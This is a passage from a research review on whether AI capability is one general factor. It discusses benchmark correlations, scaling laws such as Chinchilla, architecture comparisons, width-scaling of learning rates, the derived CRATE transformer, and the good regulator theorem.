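Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, try to show that the world suits neural networks. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the data, as AIXI's prior does. Nearly all possible datasets are noise. Fewer than one in 500,000 random strings of bits can be shortened by 20 bits or more, but Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of most of the real datasets they tried by far more than that.

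Goldblum and colleagues also found that networks are biased toward simple patterns. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, gave number sequences exponentially lower probabilities the longer the formulas needed to produce them, and larger versions had a stronger bias toward simple sequences. Untrained networks with random weights also tended to produce simple sequences. The researchers also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and turned each row into a picture, with one pixel for each column. Small networks designed for photographs learned to predict well from these pictures, although the pixels were in no meaningful order.

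This is good evidence that one learner can handle many ordinary problems, but it doesn't show that the learner is universal. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a transformer does a limited amount of computation on each input, so it can't carry out some simple algorithms that need more steps.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all search methods do equally well on average across a set of equally likely problems. If you take any problem in the set and shuffle which input gets which output, the result must also be in the set. Maps of real landscapes don't meet this condition, because shuffling the heights would turn the hills into noise. Igel and Toussaint think most types of problem that matter in practice don't meet it either.

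The theorems rule out any ranking of learners that holds regardless of the problems they face. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from them that "general learning" is meaningless until someone specifies which tasks are likely. The Legg-Hutter measure has the same difficulty, because its scores depend on how it weights different environments. A single learner could still be the best at everything people want from AI, but we can find out how close real systems come to this only by measuring them.

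### A general factor in benchmark scores

To find out, researchers treat AI models like students who have all taken the same exams. The exams are *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions or tasks. If the benchmarks measured unrelated abilities, a model's score on one would say nothing about its score on another. If they are all correlated, a weighted total of the scores can capture most of the differences between models. Statisticians call the total that captures the most the *first principal component*. When $k$ benchmarks all have the same correlation $r$ with one another, its share of the variance is

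$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}$$

For twelve unrelated benchmarks this is only 8%. If they all have a correlation of 0.79, it is 81%.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found nearly the same figure in real scores. In July 2026, Zhu copied results from a public leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. The data included 96 configurations (a configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as how long it reasons before answering) with scores on all twelve of the study's benchmarks. The benchmarks covered academic knowledge, coding, long documents and simulated professional work. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component captured 79.4% of the variance.

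Several other studies found a strong general factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used by far the most models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from the same leaderboard as Zhu, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for models from several companies. But *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors instead of one.

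| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor with 65.6% of the variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component with 90% |
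| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | First component with 79.4% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers used different benchmarks and statistical methods. The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding which are large enough to keep. Zhu mentions a 2026 study by Maimon and others that kept eight. But these results conflict less than they seem to, because Burnell's three factors had something in common. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that the comprehension factor had correlations of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling.

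Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks. For pairs from different categories, such as maths and coding, the median was still 0.68. Epoch takes this as a reason to combine benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They assume that each model has one capability $C$, and that each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model's expected score is then

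$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, with difficulties of 140 and 160. A model with a capability of 150 should score 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. If one model has taken only the easier benchmark and scored 73%, and another has taken only the harder one and scored 27%, both get a capability of 150. The method can therefore compare an old model with a new one even if they have never taken the same test.

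The scale ranks systems but has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the size of the steps comes from the statistical model's assumptions, as it does with IQ. A rise from 130 to 140 isn't necessarily the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. The index also assumes that capability is one quantity. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability probably depends on several skills, but found that the single number predicts benchmark scores well.

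### What one number leaves out

Some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for date reduced the factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, this estimate is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no drop at all. Krakauer made a similar adjustment, and his first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. The general factor therefore seems weaker among models of the same age, but it doesn't disappear.

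Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports signs of a second, much smaller dimension, which was only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at *agentic* tasks, in which a model takes many steps by itself, but bad at vision and maths. Anthropic's Claude models often show this pattern, hence the name "Claudiness".

Zhu tested whether extra dimensions help by hiding one benchmark and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, the average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors also improved predictions for most of the other benchmarks. The advantage disappeared when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, though these were less accurate overall. A buyer who looked only at the average would lose a little information.

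Krakauer thinks the general factor has begun to break up as companies build models that specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. But the first group had eight models and the second only four, and he accepts that these are too few to confirm a second factor. When he added the models one at a time in order of release, the share stayed above 90%.

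He also removed the general factor from his five benchmarks, and most of the correlations that remained were negative. They averaged −0.24, which he sees as evidence of specialised abilities under the general one. The average is very weak evidence of this, because all five benchmarks had almost equal weight in the general factor, so what is left of a model's five scores must add up to about zero. Five equally variable numbers that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25, whether or not the models specialise. The individual correlations are more interesting, with 0.59 between competition maths and graduate-level science and 0.53 between school maths and coding.

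A more serious limitation is that nearly all these systems are language models trained in similar ways on similar text. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that highly specialised models may score low on the index even if they are very capable in their own field. Humans don't fit the scale well either. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post that tries to put people and AI models on one scale, reports that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for the models. No single order of difficulty works for both, so the post extends the index to four separate skills.

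The evidence that capability is one quantity therefore comes mostly from a single family of designs. A company could use that quantity to compare its next language model with the last one, but would have little reason to expect the same correlations in a completely new kind of system.

### Correlated scores without a common mechanism

Psychologists have argued about a similar pattern for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he suggested that a general intelligence, $g$, was responsible. According to Krakauer, the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in people's scores. He distinguishes between $g$ as a well-established statistical pattern and $g$ as a single capacity that causes the pattern, which is not well established.

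Godfrey Thomson described in 1916 how the pattern could arise without such a capacity. Suppose people have 100 independent abilities, and each test draws equally on 50 of them, picked at random. Any two tests will share about 25 abilities, so their correlation will be about 25/50, or 0.5. With twelve tests, the first component captures about 54% of the variance. This is within the usual range for people, although none of the 100 abilities is general.

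A more recent explanation is that different abilities help one another develop. Someone who reads well, for example, will find it easier to learn history and science.

Skills in AI models also have obvious common causes. A company that doubles the size of a network and its training data may improve hundreds of separate skills at once. Zhu notes that Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of weights in a model. Ilić and Gignac suggest that the models may have general achievement rather than general intelligence, just as a student can know a lot about many subjects without being good at unfamiliar problems. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with Minsky's view that a mind consists of many different mechanisms.

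A 2026 brain-imaging study by Ramsey Wilcox, Aron Barbey and colleagues supports this separation between pattern and mechanism. They compared the brain networks and test scores of 831 adults, and then of another 145. The University of Notre Dame, where Wilcox and Barbey work, reports that differences in general intelligence correlated with properties of the whole brain, such as how well its long-distance connections link specialised areas. No single region or network accounted for the differences.

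The study is correlational, so it can't show that these properties cause intelligence. But it suggests that a system can have a general factor without having a general-purpose part. Barbey suggests that general intelligence in AI may likewise require more than adding or enlarging specialised abilities. That is possible, but scans of human brains are weak evidence for it, since an AI system might become equally flexible in some other way. The result doesn't clearly support pluralism either. If intelligence depends on how the whole system is organised, one theory of organisation might apply to both brains and machines.

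A company that keeps building the same kind of system can rely on the correlations between scores without knowing what causes them. The cause matters when the company changes the design. If scores are correlated because all current models learn from similar text, a system that learned mainly from robot cameras might be excellent at handling objects and hopeless at law.

### Uneven abilities and the software around a model

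Some tests don't follow the general trend. *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (*Nautilus*, 2026) presents an interview with Hector Zenil of King's College London, whose team tests how well models can find the rule behind a sequence and use it to continue or reproduce the sequence. Some newer models did worse than the versions they replaced. Zenil attributes this to companies optimising their models for tests of humanlike intelligence. If he is right, the general factor partly reflects which abilities companies choose to improve. He also says that companies now connect language models to software that works with logic and symbols, and that these combined systems are the ones solving old mathematical problems.

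ARC-AGI-3 illustrates both unevenness and the effect of other software. It is a benchmark of small interactive environments, similar to video games, in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve all the environments. The best AI model scored about 0.5%, although similar models already did well on many difficult academic benchmarks.

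Six months later, the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores from the same day for one model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The model scored 62.7% with the standard *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the environment. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's working context. The foundation treats the first score as the fair one for comparing companies.

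The rise from 0.5% gives realists some support, since a large gap closed quickly as models improved generally. But in March, a high score on other benchmarks would have been a very poor guide to how well a model could do on this one.

The two scores for Astra also make it unclear what has the capability. The model was the same both times, so the weights alone don't determine capability. One answer is to measure the model and its harness as a single system. A designer's theory would then have to include the harness as well as the architecture, data and training. That would be difficult for a company whose customers use its model with their own software, because it would have to predict the capability of combinations that didn't exist when it released the model.

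### Do networks converge on the same representation?

Benchmark scores can't show whether two networks work in similar ways inside. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues looked for such similarity and proposed that as networks improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave, with pictures and text as two kinds of shadow cast by the same world.

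The numbers inside two networks don't correspond, so Huh and colleagues compared which things each network treats as similar. Suppose you give a vision model 1,000 pictures and a language model their captions. For each picture, you list the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly, then do the same for each caption with the language model. If a picture's list and its caption's list share four items, that picture scores 0.4. The average over all the pictures measures how similar the models are. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance.

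Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on more tasks were more alike. Better language models were also more like vision models, but the highest similarity score between a language model and a vision model was only about 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score reflected strong agreement obscured by noise or major differences.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), by Rishi Jha and colleagues, provides further support. They trained a program to translate one model's representations of text into another's without giving it any examples of the same text represented by both models. This could hardly work unless the two models arranged texts in a similar way. But their main results were for pairs of text models, which are easier to translate between than a text model and an image model.

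In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić disputed part of the hypothesis. They showed that common measures of similarity tend to give higher scores to larger networks, whether or not the networks have anything in common. To correct for this, they compared each score with the scores they got after shuffling the data so that pairs no longer matched. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations then disappeared. Different networks still placed the same items close together, but the distances between items did not match.

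The narrower claim is still useful to someone who wants a unified theory. If models trained on pictures and models trained on text represent even roughly the same things as similar, the structure of the world must explain part of what they learn, and a theory of that structure would apply to both. But models with similar representations can still differ in capability. For example, two networks could both represent a red traffic light as similar to a stop sign even if only one of them could drive.

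## Have theories predicted which designs would perform well?

The fairest test of a theory of capability is whether it predicted the better design before anyone built it or only explained the design's success afterwards. By this standard, scaling laws have one famous success in predicting the best model size, but theory has a much weaker record on architecture.

### The Chinchilla prediction

By 2022, DeepMind had trained a language model called Gopher with 280 billion parameters, which is another word for weights. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked whether a different model would have been a better use of the same computation. They trained over 400 smaller models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

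$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the training data. $E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can always guess the next word. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the training data grow. The published fit was $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$.

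Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a model a quarter of Gopher's size can train on more than four times as much text for about the same cost. The formula favours the smaller model:

| | Gopher | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.0521 | 0.0835 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.2511 | 0.1632 |
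| Predicted loss, including $E$ | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained the smaller model, Chinchilla. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It did worse than Gopher in only four subjects.

This was a genuine prediction, because they chose the design before training it. But it was only one comparison at large scale, and Chinchilla's newer version of the training algorithm also helped a little. The formula predicted only the loss. Nobody calculated the 67.6% in advance, and 73 forecasters had on average expected the best model of June 2023 to score only 63.4%.

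Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had earlier derived a different scaling law in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss fell along smooth curves, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. They calculated that a company with ten times as much computation should make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the company should multiply both by about 3.2.

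*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces much of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team counted parameters and to the small size of their models. The team left out the weights that turn words and their positions into numbers. Those weights make up about 6.6 million of the 7 million in a network with 2 layers and a width of 128, but only about 5% of the total in one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. By Kaplan's count, the larger network has 3,750 times as many weights as the smaller one, but the true ratio is about 220. A law can therefore fit its data very well and still lead to bad choices about larger models.

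### Corrections to the formula

The Chinchilla formula needed corrections too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots on one of Hoffmann's charts. When they fitted the formula again, they got

$$L=1.8172+\frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}}+\frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 distorted the predictions further. The published margins of error were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

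The corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.974 for Chinchilla and 2.000 for Gopher. The ranking stays the same, but the predicted gap is less than half as large. The correction matters more for the choice of model size, because it lowers the recommended ratio from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla used. Hoffmann and colleagues had also estimated the best size by two other methods, and both gave a ratio close to 20, so the error didn't lead them to a poor choice.

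*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives how the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with the compute budget. If the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, the ratio hardly changes. Multiplying the budget by a thousand lowers the ratio by about 16% with the corrected exponents, but nearly doubles it with the published ones.

Researchers have since proposed laws that extrapolate better. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula becomes less accurate the further it extrapolates beyond the computation used in the runs it was fitted to, and offers a replacement. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with the way Kaplan's formula linked size and data. On one collection of training runs, the combined formula cut the error in predicting larger models by about two-thirds.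 For the furthest extrapolations, it did no better than Chinchilla's formula when both were fitted to the full collection, but much better when both were fitted to a more limited selection of runs.

### When a lower loss doesn't help

Customers care about what a model can do, which doesn't always improve as its loss falls. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, it was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly or got worse.

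They also found that changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. Small changes in the experiment mattered too. On one test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean law in another. Their data came from only two earlier projects, so the 39% may not hold elsewhere, although the tasks were well known.

Part of the problem is that the loss is an average over every token. Suppose five tokens in a text of 1,000 are the answers to sums. If a model's loss on each of those five falls from 4 to 2, the model has become much better at arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.01.

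*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict task scores from the losses on individual tokens. The network's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks, 44% less than the error of the usual formulas. The method could save a company money, but it adds little understanding, because engineers would be using one network they can't explain to predict another. It also needs loss measurements from already-trained models.

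*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a more encouraging result from 2025 by Mayilvahanan and others. Models trained on the same data to the same loss had about the same capability, even if they differed in size and architecture. If this were true in general, a designer could rank architectures by predicting their loss alone. But older comparisons of architectures include some clear exceptions.

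### Which architecture improves fastest?

Kaplan and colleagues found that the shape of a transformer hardly affects its performance if its total size stays the same. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, the most popular recurrent networks before transformers. The LSTMs did about as well on the first words of a passage but worse on later ones, because they made less use of distant context. This difference helped explain why transformers were better, but engineers had introduced them three years earlier and already knew they worked well.

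In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained over 100 models with ten different architectures on the same text. They then trained each model further on language tasks and tested it, including on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. The results varied among the architectures, which included the Evolved Transformer, found by an automated search for better designs; the Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers; and the Performer, which uses an approximation to save computation on long texts.

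| Architecture | Loss, tiny model | Loss, large model | SuperGLUE, tiny model | SuperGLUE, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.47 | 1.61 | 56.9 | 78.3 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 1.62 | 57.1 | 77.1 |
| Funnel Transformer | 2.58 | 1.69 | 49.4 | 67.1 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.16 | 48.8 | 52.4 |

The Evolved Transformer was slightly ahead at the smallest size but behind at the larger one, even though it used more computation there. The ordinary transformer improved fastest with scale of the ten architectures, though it wasn't always the best at a given size. Tay and colleagues learned this by training the models, not from a theory.

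Their results also include exceptions to the rule that models with the same loss are equally capable. An even larger Funnel Transformer reached a loss of 1.61, the same as the large ordinary transformer, but it scored 68.0 on SuperGLUE, while the ordinary transformer scored 78.3. Some architectures with a good loss did even worse on the tasks. Tay and colleagues suggest that networks based on *convolutions*, operations that combine neighbouring words, are badly equipped to compare separate parts of their input, which SuperGLUE often requires.

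A scaling law covers only the family of designs it was fitted to, so it can't predict which of two architectures will perform better. Suppose architecture X has a loss of $C^{-0.05}$ above the minimum and architecture Y has $1.3\,C^{-0.08}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation relative to the smallest training run. X is still ahead with 100 times as much computation, at 0.79 against 0.90, but Y is ahead with a million times as much, at 0.43 against 0.50. An engineer who has only measured X can't predict this change because they don't know Y's coefficient or exponent.

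Training small versions of both would help, but the measurements would have to be very accurate. Y overtakes X at about 6,300 times the smallest run. If Y's exponent were 0.07 instead of 0.08, Y would overtake X at about 500,000 times the smallest run.

The same problem can arise when two kinds of network follow a law of the same form. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the formula to diffusion models, which fill in text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. The exponents were similar to Chinchilla's, but the best design for a given amount of compute used 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data and a correspondingly smaller model. Anyone who relied on Chinchilla's numbers would have made their diffusion model much too large.

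### How much came from architecture?

A 2024 study by Anson Ho and others estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of this gain. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than half the computation.

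The improvements also overlapped. The separate gains, including the one from replacing an LSTM, multiply to 21.7, but the modern transformer was only 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTM. Even a designer with good measurements of every part couldn't have predicted how well the whole would work by multiplying the gains.

The gain from transformers grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to 2023 computing budgets and estimated a 352-fold gain from LSTMs to early transformers, and a further 3.7-fold gain from Kaplan's scaling recommendations to Chinchilla's. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the improvement they could account for.

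These estimates are uncertain. All the networks had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figure for 2023 extends the trend far beyond the data. Nobody has spent as much effort on making LSTMs work at large scale, and better settings might narrow the gap. It's also unclear how many companies followed Kaplan's advice.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the most valuable improvements may look unimpressive in small tests. A design could even do worse than its rivals at small scale but better at large scale. This makes a theory harder to check, but also more desirable, because a company can't always find the best design by trying small versions.

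*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because they knew computing power was growing. If so, the history of AI is better evidence of which algorithms people looked for than of which ones are possible.

### Predicting what an architecture can compute

Theorists can sometimes prove that an architecture is bad at a particular kind of problem. Transformers have trouble with long chains of updates, such as tracking a ball under cups that are repeatedly swapped. Recurrent networks can do this, but they have trouble copying a long passage exactly because their running summary of the input has a fixed size. A *hybrid* model, which has both kinds of layer, might therefore do better than either.

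Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Olmo Hybrid* that a hybrid can also solve some problems related to running computer code that neither kind of layer can solve alone. They then replaced three-quarters of the layers in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer, with recurrent ones. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's MMLU score with 49% fewer training tokens and its loss on web text with 35% fewer.

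This is one of the better cases for theory, since the proofs gave a reason to expect hybrids to work and the comparison was large and fairly well controlled. But several companies had already trained hybrids, and the benefits didn't appear quite where the theory might lead us to expect. After the main training run, the hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on coding tests (17.1 to 19.6) but higher in maths (27.0 to 23.3). After further training, it was slightly ahead in coding too. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that it wasn't clear why solving special formal problems should help with general knowledge questions, and they developed an explanation for the better scaling afterwards.

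A more precise test would be to predict which individual words each architecture should do well on. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) derives such predictions from the theory. Transformers should be good at repeating something from earlier in the text, such as the name of an organisation, recurrent layers should help when the next word depends on a series of changes, and hybrids should do best where a text requires both. A theory like this could explain why one design suits certain tasks better, but a designer would still need to know how often those tasks come up.

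### Tuning a large network on a small one

Theory clearly came before practice in the choice of some training settings. The best learning rate for a small network used to be wrong for a large one. Trying many learning rates on the large network was far too expensive, so engineers often had to guess. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues solved much of this problem in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), with a set of rules called the *maximal update parametrization*.

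The rules come from working out how a network changes as it gets wider. Each unit adds up the signals from every unit in the previous layer. The weights start out random, so many of these signals cancel out. But training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so their effects add up. If a layer is 16 times wider and each weight changes by the same amount as before, the total change in a unit's output is about 16 times larger, which can make training unstable.

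According to the theory, engineers who use Adam, a common training algorithm, should therefore divide the learning rate of the middle layers by the factor by which the width increases. If 0.01 works best at a width of 256, they should use 0.000625 at a width of 4,096, which is 16 times larger. The theory has different rules for the first and last layers and for the random starting weights. The best settings for a small network, adjusted by all these rules, should be close to the best for a large one.

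Yang and colleagues tested this on large models that other teams had already tuned. They tuned a network with 13 million parameters and used its settings to train a version of BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters. The resulting model did better than the published results, and all the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. They then used a 40-million-parameter network to choose the settings for a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. This model also did better than the published results, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the training.

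The theory made a useful prediction about networks that nobody had trained, and experiments confirmed it. This is the kind of result that supporters of learning mechanics hope for, but the theory has a narrow purpose. Engineers still have to find the best learning rate by trying different values on the small network. The theory mainly covers changes in width, so using the same settings for a deeper network or a longer training run depends more on experiment. It can make a good version of a chosen architecture cheaper to train, but it gives no reason to choose that architecture over another.

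### A transformer derived from a principle

Yaodong Yu, Sam Buchanan and colleagues tried something more ambitious in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023). They began with a principle about what a network should learn and derived an architecture from it, called CRATE. The principle is that a good representation should be compact and simple without making everything look the same. They express it as a quantity for the network to maximise:

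$$R(Z)-R^{c}(Z)-\lambda\lVert Z\rVert_0$$

Here $Z$ is the network's representation of its input, such as the patches of a picture. $R(Z)$ is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the whole representation, so a high value means the representation keeps different things apart. $R^c(Z)$ is the number of bits needed when the network can use a separate simple code for each kind of pattern, and a low value means each kind is compact. The last term penalizes representations with many nonzero numbers, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

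Each layer of CRATE improves this quantity in two steps. One step compresses the representation, and its equations turn out to be very similar to *attention*, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input. The other step sets many of the numbers in the representation to zero and replaces the other main part of a transformer layer. The principle determines the form of these steps, but ordinary training still sets the weights, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains.

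On ImageNet, a test of recognising 1,000 kinds of object in photographs, CRATE did a little worse than ordinary vision transformers:

| Network | Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, tiny | 5.7 million | 71.5% |
| Ordinary transformer, small | 22 million | 72.4% |
| CRATE, base | 23 million | 70.8% |
| CRATE, large | 78 million | 71.3% |

At about the same size, CRATE was only 1.6 points behind. But its largest version did slightly worse than an ordinary transformer with less than a tenth as many parameters. Yu and colleagues said they had made the simplest possible choices and weren't trying to compete with heavily engineered models. A later version reached 85.1%, partly because of more training data and changes to the step that sets numbers to zero.

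CRATE shows that a general principle can lead to a working design, but not that anyone could have used the principle to predict which design would be best. Yu and colleagues derived something like a transformer six years after engineers had invented it. The principle would be more impressive if it led to an unfamiliar architecture that then outperformed the existing ones.

CRATE's strongest advantage may be that people can understand it better. Each layer has a known purpose, so researchers can check whether the layer achieves it, and in their experiments the layers did make the representation more compact. The longer version of *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) also reports that CRATE's internal representations were much easier to interpret than those of ordinary transformers. A company worried about safety might accept slightly worse performance in exchange for this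 interpretability, if it also held in much larger models.

### Computation and chips

The best designs may perform well for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods work best in the long run because they make use of ever cheaper computation. Researchers keep trying to build in their own knowledge, he wrote, which helps at first but later holds progress back. In chess, many of them studied how people understand the game, but Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching huge numbers of moves. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

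Most of his evidence was about the past, but the essay has held up well as a prediction. Since 2019, companies have made language models far more capable by training them with much more computation. Gundlach's results also fit, because the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with computation. However, better algorithms still matter. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites evidence that the computation needed for language models to reach a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months.

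Sara Hooker offered a different explanation in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), where she argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Researchers had known for decades how to train networks with many layers, but the method became practical only when they began to use graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012, a team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, according to Hooker, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

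Transformers may have benefited in this way too. During training, they can process all the words of a passage at once, which suits graphics chips, while an LSTM must process them in order. Gundlach and colleagues counted arithmetic operations instead of hours, so the speed of the chips can't directly explain the advantage they measured. But training speed may have led researchers to spend years improving transformers and to neglect LSTMs. The recurrent layers in Olmo Hybrid offer some support for this idea, because recurrent networks became competitive again once newer types like these could process many words in parallel during training and so use the same chips efficiently.

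Neither explanation needs a theory of intelligence, but each is a general claim about designs. Sutton's claim implies that a company should choose the design that improves most with more computation. Hooker's implies that the winner depends on the available chips, so a theory would have to take them into account. Both could be part of a unified theory of capability, but neither is precise enough to rank two new designs. Many methods can use a lot of computation, so the company would still have to measure how much each one gains from it. ALBERT, for example, another of the architectures that Tay and colleagues tested, got worse as they made it larger.

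Hooker's argument also weakens the evidence for other theories. If a theory implies that transformers are the best architecture, their success is weaker evidence for it, because they would also have succeeded if they merely suited graphics chips. Nobody has spent as much on chips built for the designs that lost.

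## What can be proved about every capable agent

Scaling laws and comparisons of architectures cover only the kinds of design that somebody has already trained. A proof that every agent that performs well enough must have a certain property would also apply to any future system that performs that well, whatever engineers build it from. Unlike theorems about AIXI, which describe one ideal agent, the theorems in this section cover any agent that meets some standard. They concern what a capable agent knows, whether it has consistent goals, whether it seeks power, and whether anyone could check that it is safe.

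### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that the best and simplest regulator of a system must have the same structure as the system. If so, engineers who want to control a system well must make a model of it.

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a regulator sees the state of a system and chooses a response, and the two together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Suppose the system is the weather and the outcome is the temperature of a room. If the regulator sometimes responds to cold weather by heating the room to 20°C and sometimes by heating it to 18°C, it could make the temperature more predictable by always using one of the two responses. If two responses give the same temperature, the simplest regulator uses only one. The best and simplest regulator therefore always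 responds to the same weather in the same way, and Conant and Ashby call this fixed rule a model of the weather.

This is a very weak sense of "model". If one button holds the room at 20°C in any weather, the best and simplest regulator always presses it. That rule counts as a model even though it contains no information about the weather. A regulator that holds the room at a steady 90°C is also perfect by the theorem's standard. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that the definition applies even to systems that use no internal model, so the theorem is no evidence that good agents need one.

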